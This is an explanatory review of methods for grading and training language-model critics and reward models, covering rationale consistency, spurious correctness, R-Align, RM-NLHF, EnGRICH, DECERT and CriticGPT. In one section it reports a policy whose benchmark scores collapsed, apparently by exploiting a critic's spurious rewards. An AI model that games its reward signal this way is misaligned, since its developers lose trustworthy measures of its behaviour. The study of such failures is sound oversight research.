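Suppose a critic judges 100 comparisons. In 60 of them its critique is sound and the verdict is right. In the other 40 the critique is unsound and the verdict is a guess, so 20 of those are right as well. The critic's accuracy is 80%, and 20 of its 80 right verdicts, a quarter, are spurious successes. More generally, if s is the share of sound critiques and k is the number of possible answers,

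spurious share of right verdicts = ((1 − s) / k) / (s + (1 − s) / k)

The same critic's spurious share falls to 14% when there are four responses to choose from, as in most of RewardBench 2, and to less than 0.1% when there are 1,000 possible answers, as in a maths problem.

This simple model fits the measured rates fairly well. Gemini's spurious share of 26.1% implies that 59% of its critiques were sound and that its accuracy should be about 79%. Its actual accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 82%. For the small RM-R1 critic, the model predicts 69%, and it scored 65%. Real critics don't guess at random, because shortcuts such as choosing the longer response often beat chance.

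### How many of people's reasons does the critic find?

The Qwen team developed a measure called rationale consistency, which gives partial credit for each human reason that a critic also finds. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments from HelpSteer3 into atomic reasons, each making one specific criticism. It drops vague remarks, repetitions and statements that contradict one another. The researchers kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven reasons each.
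2. The critic lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Every critic has to list the same number of reasons, for example five, so none can gain by listing dozens.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1, as in RightDiff's process reward. A remark such as "the code has a logical error" earns nothing if it doesn't say where the error is.
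4. Under a one-to-one rule, each of the critic's reasons can match at most one human reason.

The result is

rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human reasons)

Without the one-to-one rule, a broad reason like "Response B follows the instructions better" might earn credit for several specific reasons at once, such as a word limit, a missing name and a wrong format.

The team's main example is a request for advertisements for "Tips", with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The human experts preferred Response B. They faulted Response A for never naming the product, using hashtags and exceeding 100 characters, and they faulted Response B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance.

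OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose Response B. The smaller model's critique praised B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, "Under 100 Characters". It didn't count the characters in either response or mention that A left out the name, and its reasons matched none of the four. The larger model's critique pointed out that A broke the limit and left out the name, and that B lacked the words "in advance". It matched three of the four reasons and scored 75%.

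A similar gap appeared across the whole benchmark. The researchers tested 19 models and found that o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its rationale consistency was much lower. Developers who looked only at verdict accuracy would have had little reason to choose one model over the other in either pair.

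Even the best models scored only about 0.4. The score is the share of the human experts' reasons that a critic recovers, so 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the critic's own reasons were wrong. A critic limited to five reasons can score at most 5/7, or about 0.71, when the experts gave seven.

### Does the critic find the reason that decided the comparison?

Lai and colleagues, at StepFun and Tsinghua University, pass a critique if it identifies the decisive reason for a preference, even if it misses others. Gemini 3 Pro first writes a reference explanation. For HelpSteer3, it combines the comments of three human experts. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such comments, so Gemini justifies the preference label it is given. Gemini then acts as the meta-critic and checks whether each critique contains the decisive factors from the reference. For example, a critique that mentions only tone fails if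 the reference points to a calculation error.

The researchers report the share of right verdicts whose critiques fail, which they call spurious correctness. They also report a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons with both a right verdict and a critique that passes:

fidelity = verdict accuracy × (1 − spurious share of right verdicts)

The table gives results for HelpSteer3, in percent. RRM-32B and RM-R1 are specialised critics, and the others are general-purpose models.

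| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Spurious share | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

The models' accuracies are within six points of each other, but their fidelity scores range from 31% to 74%. RRM-32B is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but when its judgment is correct, the reason it gives is usually wrong.

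These results are compatible with a rationale consistency of 0.4, although they look much better for the strongest models. A critic can notice the factual error that decided a comparison and still miss three smaller faults that the annotators also listed.

Gemini 3 Pro's score is less trustworthy than the others because Gemini also wrote the references and judged the matches. Its spurious share was below 2% on the two datasets without human comments, but this may only show that its critiques match its own references. GPT-5 and Claude had no such advantage and still did far better than the specialised critics, so that gap is more believable than Gemini's lead.

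The measured rate of flawed critiques depends heavily on the method. Lai and colleagues found that 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques, less than half the 26.1% that the RM-NLHF team reported for the same model and dataset.

### Can these measures be trusted?

All three measures use people's reasons, or a model's reconstruction of them, as the standard. But annotators write down only some of what matters. In one HelpSteer3 comparison, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. Response A assumes the user means her minister Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5 objected that this overlooked Douglas Hurd, another of her ministers. One annotator had also mentioned Hurd's real first name, but the extraction step discarded the remark because it didn't criticise either response. GPT-5's objection was reasonable, but it therefore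 matched nothing on the human list.

GPT-5 lost no marks for the unmatched reason, because rationale consistency ignores such reasons, and it got full marks for its other points. However, a critic could also add invented faults without losing marks. RM-NLHF instead uses an F1 score, which combines the share of human arguments that the critic found with the share of the critic's arguments that match a human one. If people gave two main arguments and the critic gives four, one of which matches, the two shares are 1/2 and 1/4 and the F1 score is 0.33. The F1 score penalises invented faults, but also real ones that no annotator wrote down.

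Annotators can also misread a request. In the "Tips" example, the experts took the limit of 100 to mean characters, but the user may have meant words. A critic that read it as words could be right and would still lose credit.

An important missing comparison is how much two experts' lists would overlap. If one expert typically recovered only half of another's reasons, 0.4 would be a respectable score. People probably often raise different points, since most of NVIDIA's extracted principles failed filters that included a test of agreement between annotators. Annotators also disagreed when the Qwen team built a second test set from creative writing. Three annotators judged each of 350 comparisons, and the team kept only the 207 on which they agreed. These comparisons are probably easier than usual, which affects what the scores on this set measure.

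Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison may have several valid explanations, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models mostly give the same reasons as the reference. The low spurious shares of GPT-5 and Claude partly support this claim. However, language models may share preferences and blind spots, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

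Every measure also relies on a language model to do the matching. To check theirs, the RM-NLHF team labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested several automatic methods:

| Model doing the checking | Judges the critique directly | Compares its main arguments with the human critique's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

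GPT-5-mini was much better at judging critiques when it had a human critique to compare them with. Without one, it did no better than chance, so it is risky to rely on a language model alone to decide whether critiques are sound.

A sample of 49 is very small, though. Gemini's 91.8% is 45 correct decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. Gemini's errors also distort the measured rates of flawed critiques. If it wrongly rejected 8% of sound critiques and wrongly accepted 8% of flawed ones, a measured rate of 26% would correspond to a true rate of about 21%. That would still be a substantial problem, but the method isn't precise enough to justify the decimals in the published figures.

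Lai and colleagues ran a similar check on 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B, all of which had reached the right verdict. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.90). The annotators were asked whether each critique was consistent with the reference, so this check supports the matching but gives little evidence about whether the reference itself was right.

The Qwen team ran the most extensive checks. They inspected 93 of GPT-5's lists of atomic reasons and found that they faithfully reflected the original comments. They then repeated the matching with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model than the one they normally used, and the scores barely changed (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked in a similar order on the creative writing set, which different annotators had labelled (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

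These checks suggest that rationale consistency gives a stable ranking of critics. They are weaker evidence that its absolute values are accurate, because two matching models can make the same mistakes and both test sets depend on what annotators chose to write. A difference as large as the one between o3 and o3-mini is therefore meaningful, but the figure of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a human baseline.

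### Does the critique help to revise a response?

Another measure of a critique is how much it helps an editor revise the response. In the ice example, an editor who reads "Response A has 30 words and the limit is 20" knows exactly what to change. "Response B is plainer" may be a fair reason for a preference, but it helps the editor much less.

The RM-NLHF team tested this with two 7-billion-parameter critics. The first learned only from whether its verdicts were right, and the second also learned from human critiques. A small policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and the second critic selected the best two. Each critic then critiqued that pair, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a revised response, with strict instructions to change only what the critique called for. The table also includes a simpler procedure in which each critic picks the best of eight responses, without revision.

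| Procedure | Critic learned from | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own response | – | 62.9 | 77.1 | 3.4 |
| Best of eight | Verdicts | 66.0 | 75.0 | 4.3 |
| Best of eight | Verdicts and human critiques | 67.6 | 86.0 | 4.6 |
| Revision | Verdicts | 67.0 | 82.3 | 6.6 |
| Revision | Verdicts and human critiques | 68.4 | 87.2 | 7.0 |

The critic that learned from human critiques gave more useful advice on all three tests, most clearly on code, where the difference was 4.9 points. However, revising answers using its critiques improved on its best-of-eight selection results by only 0.8 points in maths and 1.2 in code.

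Gemini is far more capable than either critic, so it may have corrected errors that the critiques described only vaguely. Giving it an empty critique, or a critique of a different response, would show how much of the improvement came from Gemini itself. A human reader might also benefit from different things in a critique, such as an explanation of why an answer is wrong.

A critic whose critiques are useful for revision can still give bad verdicts. It might describe the faults in both responses accurately but weigh them wrongly against each other. The critique would still help an editor, but a policy trained on the verdict would get the wrong reward. Some researchers nevertheless train critics on the revisions that their critiques produce.

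### Does a policy trained on the critic improve?

Developers who want a critic for training care most about how good the resulting policy is, and benchmark scores don't reliably predict this. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. For reinforcement learning, they found that the best reward model depends on the training setup. A reward model from a different model family than the policy can produce a much worse policy, even if it has a higher benchmark score than one from the same family.

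Lai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with RRM-32B as the critic and the other with Qwen3-14B. The two critics have nearly the same verdict accuracy. Each copy earned +1 when its critic preferred its response to a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise. Both copies' rewards rose steadily. On separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the scores of the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while those of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's much larger share of spurious successes, which the copy could have learned to exploit.

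They then correlated the scores of seven critics with the average benchmark scores of the policies trained using those critics. A correlation of 1 would mean that a critic's score perfectly predicts its policy's score, and 0 would mean that the two scores have no linear relationship.

| Critic's score | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
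| Fidelity | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Fidelity appears to be a far better predictor, but much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Recalculated from the paper's full results for the other six critics, the HelpSteer3 correlations are about 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. On the other two datasets, the correlation for verdict accuracy rises to about 0.65, compared with 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on all three datasets, but six critics are too few to establish how large its advantage is.

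RRM-32B was also built on an older model from DeepSeek, whereas the other six critics are versions of Qwen3, like the policy. This difference is unrelated to RRM-32B's critiques, so Malik and colleagues' finding about model families offers another possible explanation for the collapse.

The six also include a small counterexample. A version of Qwen3-14B trained only on the correctness of its verdicts had lower fidelity than the original on all three datasets (40.1% against 44.5% on HelpSteer3), yet the policy trained on it did slightly better, averaging 59.4 against 59.1. A spurious success may do little harm if the reason happens to favor better answers for most of the policy's responses.

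Testing critics through policies is slow and expensive, and the result applies to one policy, one set of prompts and one training procedure. It often also requires another language model as a judge. RM-NLHF trained one policy with each of its two 7-billion-parameter critics and had four models compare the policies' responses. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the policy whose critic had learned from human critiques won 57.7% of the comparisons and lost 34.4%. With Kimi K2.5, it won 47.2% and lost 41.6%. All four judges favoured the same policy, but its lead ranged from about 5 to 23 points depending on the judge.

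## Can a critic be trained on people's reasons as well as their choices?

An outcome reward gives full credit for a correct verdict even when the critique behind it is unsound. Researchers have therefore begun to grade the critique too, usually by comparing it with the reasons people gave for the same preference.

Most of these reasons come from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's preference dataset. Expert annotators compared pairs of responses to requests about general topics, science, engineering and code, in several languages, and explained their choices in writing. Most other preference datasets contain only the choices. Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that asking for reasons also makes the choices more reliable, because annotators who have to explain themselves examine the responses more carefully.

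The simplest way to use the comments is to train a critic to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. *EnGRICH* tested this on 12,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. The average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 62.9% to 61.4% over seven benchmarks, and its RewardBench 2 score fell from 52.3% to 46.2%. The larger Gemma3-12B improved from 63.1% to 65.2% on average, but training with an outcome reward on a larger set of comparisons raised its average to 67.4%. A comment often records the annotator's conclusion but not the checking behind it, so a small model that copies the style may skip the checking. Mahan and colleagues also found that critiques unlike a model's own writing can make its judgments worse on new tasks.

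### A bonus or a condition

The newer methods let the critic write in its own way and then grade the result. Three of them give no credit for good reasons when the verdict is wrong, but they differ in how they grade a right verdict with bad reasons.

RM-NLHF, from Wang and colleagues (a separate team), adds a bonus to the outcome reward:

reward = −1 if the format is invalid

reward = 0 if the verdict is wrong

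reward = 1 + λ × match if the verdict is right

GPT-5-mini extracts the main arguments from the critique and from the human comment and calculates the F1 score between them. The match is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

The Qwen team multiplies instead of adding:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × average precision

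Average precision, a measure used for search engines, is higher when relevant results come first. A meta-critic matches the critic's ranked reasons with the human ones, as it does for rationale consistency. For each matched reason, the method calculates the share of reasons up to and including that rank that match a human reason. It adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human reasons.

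Suppose an annotator gave four reasons and the critic's first and third reasons match two of them. The shares of the critic's reasons that match, counted down to each of those two positions, are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67) / 4, or about 0.42. If the same two matches came fourth and fifth, the shares would be 1/4 and 2/5, and the average precision would be about 0.16. The critic therefore scores higher when it lists the reasons that mattered to people first. Unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower its score.

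R-Align, from Lai and colleagues, is stricter. It gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a meta-critic finds the decisive reason in the critique, and 0 otherwise.

The choice between a bonus and a condition affects what the critic learns. Suppose a critic judges the ice comparison four times and the annotator preferred B because of the word limit. The first judgment counts the words and chooses B. The second and third choose B for its plainer style, and the fourth chooses A. With λ set to 0.5, GRPO would calculate these advantages:

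| Reward | Right verdict, sound critique | Right verdict, unsound critique (two judgments) | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Bonus for sound reasons | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |
| Sound reasons required | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Training with RM-NLHF's bonus still makes the two unsound critiques slightly more likely, while training with R-Align's condition makes them less likely, by exactly as much as a critique with the wrong verdict. But the condition also depends more on the reference reasons being complete. A critic that chooses B because of a real fault nobody wrote down would lose the whole reward under R-Align, but only the bonus under RM-NLHF.

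One could also reward a critic for good reasons when its verdict is wrong, but the RM-NLHF team found that critiques with wrong verdicts were rarely sound. When the Qwen team rewarded reasons alone, the critic's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

### What the reasons add

Each of the three teams also trained a critic with the outcome reward alone, keeping the data and the rest of the training the same. The scores are percentages.

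| Method | Critic | Test | Outcome reward | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen team | Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen team | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen team | Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2, in pairs | 88.1 | 92.0 |
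| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | PPE preferences | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| RM-NLHF | 7-billion-parameter Qwen | Average of seven tests | 61.6 | 63.4 |

Training on the reasons never lowered a score, and it helped most on JudgeBench, where answers can be factually right or wrong. That is a little surprising, since HelpSteer3 mostly records people's preferences. The reasons may have helped there because annotators' comments point to specific errors, so a critic has to look for errors to match them.

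The critiques changed more than the verdicts did. The Qwen team's model had a rationale consistency of 25% before training. The outcome reward alone lowered this to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%, close to the best general-purpose models. Part of that gain is specific to HelpSteer3. On creative writing labelled by other annotators, the untrained model scored 24%, the outcome-only critic 17% and the critic also trained on reasons 25%, so rewarding reasons mainly prevented a loss there.

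R-Align had a similar effect on spurious successes. Lai and colleagues found that 40.0% of the 14-billion-parameter model's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound critiques before training. The outcome reward raised this share to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. However, an outcome reward doesn't always make critiques worse. It barely changed the share for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 45.8% to 44.6%, while R-Align reduced it to 34.6%.

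RM-NLHF's critiques also became more specific. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, against 1,633 for the outcome-only critic, and used "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. A varied vocabulary doesn't make a critique accurate, but a critic that gives every response the same praise probably isn't evaluating each one closely.

The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% for its 7-billion-parameter critic, but that figure leaves out one of the seven tests. Over all seven, the average is 63.4%, and the gain from training on reasons falls from 3.2 points to 1.9. That average is well below the 68.7% of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model. The 32-billion-parameter critic averaged 73.0%, slightly ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%.

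### Comparisons that nobody commented on

People have written reasons for only a small part of the available preference data. RM-NLHF tests rewarding the critic's reasons where a human comment exists and only its verdict elsewhere. This produced a worse critic than rewarding only the verdict throughout, which the paper attributes to the conflict between the two reward rules.

They therefore trained a scalar meta-critic to predict the reward that a critique would get if a human comment were available. It reads the request, both responses and the critique, and learns from the commented comparisons by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. On the other comparisons, a right verdict earns

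reward = 1 + max(0, prediction − 1)

With λ at 0.5, a prediction of 1.3 gives a bonus of 0.3, and a prediction of 0.7 gives none. A wrong verdict still gets 0, whatever the meta-critic predicts.

The meta-critic has to keep learning because the critic's writing changes during training. At each step, the team first updates the meta-critic on the newest critiques of comparisons that have comments, then uses it on the rest. A fixed meta-critic started with similar accuracy but gradually got worse. When the matching ran in parallel with the critic's writing, the whole procedure made each training step 26% longer for the smaller critic and 17% longer for the larger one.

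The team also tested whether the meta-critic should learn from the uncommented comparisons, using the verdict as a rough guide. It concluded that HelpSteer3 alone worked better, but this conclusion depends on the average that omits one test. Over all seven tests, the two versions score 63.4% and 63.3%. Including the omitted test also reduces the benefit of withholding the bonus from wrong verdicts to 0.6 points.

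Lai and colleagues filled the gap by having Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every training comparison, as it did for their benchmark. For the datasets without comments, which cover general requests, code and maths, Gemini had only the label to work from. The open model GPT-OSS-120B acted as the meta-critic during training because Gemini would have been too expensive; the two agreed fairly well, with F1 scores of 84% to 91%. R-Align is thus partly a way of teaching a small critic to reason like Gemini. If a label is wrong, the critic is trained to match Gemini's justification of the wrong label.

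### Turning comments into checklists

A single score tells the critic that a critique was poor but not what was missing. *EnGRICH*, which appeared in October 2026, keeps more of the information in the human comments by turning them into checklists. (Its researchers are at Tsinghua University and Tencent.)

The method trains two helpers alongside the critic. A checklist writer reads the request and both responses and lists the points that a good critique of them should make. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or wrong. A point is wrong if the critique addresses it but gets it wrong. The quality score is

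quality = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number wrong. With three matched, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. If the wrong point were missing instead, the score would be 6 / 8, or 0.75, so a critic does better to leave a point out than to misstate it. The score ignores everything outside the checklist, though. An invented fault costs nothing unless it contradicts one of the points.

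The critic's reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, with a graded bonus in place of the all-or-nothing one:

reward = 1 + λ × quality if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong

To prepare the helpers, a much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned human comments into model checklists and labelled sample critiques. The writer then continues to learn during the critic's training. It writes several checklists for one comparison and earns more for those that score better critiques above worse ones:

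reward = average of log σ(quality of the better critique − quality of the worse critique)

A checklist that gives the better critique 0.8 and the worse one 0.3 receives a reward of about −0.47. Swapping the scores lowers the reward to −0.97. Critiques are ranked first by their verdict and then, if the comparison has comments, by how well they cover the human reasons.

A weakness of that last rule is that a checklist can separate right verdicts from wrong ones by listing the faults of the response that the writer expects to lose. The checklist would then partly be a second opinion on the verdict, and less a test of the critique. Continued training on the commented comparisons should limit this.

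The checklists have a second use. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every verdict is wrong. In such cases, EnGRICH picks one of the failed judgments at random, shows the critic the checklist and the verifier's labels, and asks it to try again. If the new verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the old one. In a group of four, a replacement with a reward of 1.4 gets an advantage of +1.05 and the other three get −0.35 each. (EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

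The critic then learns to produce the improved judgment from the request and responses, without the checklist. The prompt for the second attempt doesn't reveal the right verdict or that the first one was wrong, so the critic can't just switch its answer. A checklist full of Response A's faults would still strongly hint at the right verdict.

### EnGRICH against its rivals

EnGRICH trained the same two models with several methods, using 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human comments. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and two tests of creative writing.

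| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human comments | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DPO | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Outcome reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen team's reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH scored highest among these methods on all seven benchmarks, with both models. It beat the outcome reward by about three points, a larger gain than RM-NLHF achieved in its own paper. The two older methods scored about the same as the outcome reward here, and slightly below it with Gemma.

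The Qwen team's method was at a disadvantage in this test. It needs a human comment for every comparison, so it trained on only 12,000 comparisons, while the outcome reward used all 60,000. For Qwen3-4B, matching the outcome reward with a fifth of the data is a respectable result. The table doesn't include a critic trained with the outcome reward on the same 12,000 comparisons, which would have shown how much the reasons contributed.

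RM-NLHF did use all the data, so its small gain in EnGRICH's test is harder to dismiss. But the original RM-NLHF work used more than twice as many comparisons and started from a model that already reasoned at length, whereas EnGRICH used Qwen3 with its longer reasoning switched off. People also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. All the gains in this section come from the developers of the method that gained, and EnGRICH's table also includes its tests of two rival methods.

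The researchers removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, using Gemma3-12B. The averages below come from their scores on the seven benchmarks. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 that came with an unsound critique.

| Version | Average accuracy | Unsound critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| No second attempts | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| No bonus for quality | 68.2 | 25.8 |
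| Bonus and second attempts only where human comments exist | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Checklist writer fixed after its initial training | 66.7 | 23.0 |

The bonus has the largest effect on the critiques. Continuing to train the checklist writer matters most for the verdicts, and without it the critic does slightly worse than one trained on the outcome reward alone. The version that grades reasons only where comments exist does no better than the outcome reward, which agrees with RM-NLHF's results from mixing two reward rules. Both results suggest that a few thousand human comments help mainly when a model can extend them reliably to other comparisons.

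Some of EnGRICH's lead may come from Qwen3.7-Max, which prepared the checklists and is far more capable than the critics. But the human comments themselves also seem to help. In another experiment, the researchers kept all 60,000 comparisons and varied the number with comments from none to 12,000. Benchmark scores and critique quality both improved as that number grew.

EnGRICH isn't the best critic available. In the same paper, UniRRM-14B, a public critic trained on different data, averaged 71.2%.

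### Grading a critique without reference reasons

Human reasons are expensive and incomplete, and a critique can be valid without resembling them. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DECERT, which tests whether a critique's claims are true, cover the important issues and lead to the verdict, without using reference reasons.

To score soundness, one model breaks the critique into claims and another checks each claim against the responses and the claims it depends on. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise. If a critique falsely reports a physics error in Response A and concludes that A is less accurate, the false report gets a low score, and so does the conclusion.

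To measure coverage, a language model that hasn't seen the critique lists up to six issues that should matter in the comparison and rates each one's importance from 1 to 3. The score is the share of the total importance that the critique's sound claims address. If the only issues listed are the word limit, rated 3, and the extra detail about molecules, rated 1, a critique that makes a sound claim about only the molecules scores 0.25.

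Decision support depends on a set of weighted criteria. For general requests, correctness and instruction following have weights of 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Each criterion gets a value between −1, which fully favours B, and +1, which fully favours A. If the critique doesn't mention a criterion, any value in that range remains possible. The method then finds the worst case for the stated verdict:

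decision support = (1 + smallest possible margin for the verdict) / 2

In the ice example, suppose a critique chooses B. It rates correctness a tie, favors B on instruction following and A on completeness, and omits clarity. The three judgments contribute 0, −0.30 and +0.25. Clarity could add between −0.15 and +0.15, so the total lies between −0.20 and +0.10. In the worst case A wins by 0.10, and the decision support is 0.45. If the critique also established that B is clearer, B would win by 0.20 and the score would rise to 0.60. A critic can therefore get a better score by discussing every criterion that could change the result.

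DECERT combines the three scores with a geometric mean, so a high score can't easily make up for a very low one:

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

total = (verdict + λ × quality) / (1 + λ)

The verdict counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Since λ is less than 1, a right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a quality of 0.43, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63.

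Sun and colleagues used these totals to choose training examples for DPO. GPT-4o wrote three judgments of each comparison and Qwen3-8B wrote five. When some verdicts were right and others wrong, the researchers paired the highest-scoring judgment with the lowest. When all eight were right, they paired a well-argued judgment with a poorly argued one if the gap was large enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from these all-correct cases, which an outcome reward can't use.

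The critic built on Qwen3-8B scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, against 73.5% for a version that learned only from verdicts. On JudgeBench, the scores were 52.0% and 48.3%, where the researchers counted a comparison as correct only if the critic was right with the two responses shown in either order. A critic built on Llama 3.1 8B gained similar amounts. Part of the gain may come from extra training pairs, since the verdict-only versions could not learn from comparisons where all eight verdicts were right and so probably trained on fewer pairs.

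The critiques also became more like human ones, although the critic had never trained on human reasons. On the Qwen team's HelpSteer3 test, the average precision of its reasons rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The order of the responses also affected the critic less. When the responses in HelpSteer3 were swapped, Qwen3-8B chose the same one 67.9% of the time before training and 81.4% afterwards, without any training on swapped pairs.

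In another test, the researchers edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important fault appeared or disappeared. The critic built on Qwen3-8B updated its assessment of that point in 93.4% of cases, compared with 87.2% before training. It repeated a claim that was no longer true in 7.3% of cases, down from 30.5%. This is good evidence that the critiques depend on what the responses contain, but not that the verdicts depend on the critiques. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's explanations may not reflect how it decides.

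DECERT relies on language models to extract the claims and decide which issues matter, so the critic learns to miss what they miss. RM-NLHF found that GPT-5-mini was no better than chance at judging a whole critique without a human critique for comparison. Checking one small claim at a time is presumably easier, but DECERT's results don't measure how often those checks are wrong.

Sun and colleagues also report that DECERT beat R-Align and other public critics, but such rankings depend heavily on test conditions. GRAM-R², for example, scored 69.8% on RM-Bench in their table and 85.7% in the Qwen team's, possibly because the scores are for versions of different sizes.

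### Policies trained on these critics

Four of the teams trained policies with their critics and compared these policies with ones trained with outcome-only critics. The RM-NLHF team compared its two policies directly with each other, and the table gives the other three teams' results. In the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval tests, a language model judges the responses.

| Critic | Test of the policy | Before training | Outcome-only critic | Critic trained on reasons |
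|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team, 30B | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen team, 30B | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| R-Align, 8B | Average of eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| R-Align, 14B | Average of eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| EnGRICH, 12B | IFEval | 84.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| EnGRICH, 12B | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 39.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
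| EnGRICH, 12B | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |

The critics trained on reasons did better in every row. The largest gain, in the Qwen team's creative writing test, is well outside the margin of error of about two points. The Qwen team suggests that creative requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit or an element to include, which a critic trained only on verdicts can overlook. On hard prompts, the two policies' margins of error overlap.

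Longer responses could also explain such gains, because language models tend to rate them higher. In the RM-NLHF experiment, however, the policy trained with the better critic won more often even though it wrote shorter responses than the other policy.

Results are less consistent on tests that a program can mark. On IFEval, the EnGRICH policy gained 2.2 points, while the policies trained with the outcome reward, the Qwen team's reward and RM-NLHF each lost about a point. On IFBench, a newer test of precise instructions, the policy trained with R-Align's 8-billion-parameter critic fell from 32.0 to 26.9, while the policy trained with the outcome-only critic fell to 30.3. The R-Align policy did better than the outcome-only policy on competition maths and code. Most of its improvement over the untrained model was on general requests marked by language models, such as those in Arena-Hard, where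 its score rose from 26.5 to 59.5.

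## What if a critic is rewarded for how useful its criticism is?

Developers can also grade a critique by whether it helps a person find a fault they would have missed, or helps a model write a better response. A critique that does either is useful, whether or not it resembles anyone's stated reasons.

### Critiques written for people

In early work of this kind, people read the critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out errors in an answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call that work the closest predecessor of CriticGPT, the critic they built at OpenAI. They used larger models, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and code ChatGPT had written for its users. They worried that people would soon be unable to spot more capable models' mistakes,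 making preference labels unreliable.

CriticGPT is based on GPT-4. It reads a programming question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer it objects to, and comments on each. It gives no preference between responses, because human labellers use its comments to reach their own judgment. The training data came from paid contractors:

1. A contractor inserts subtle bugs into code by ChatGPT and describes each one as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
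2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. The critic should miss the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
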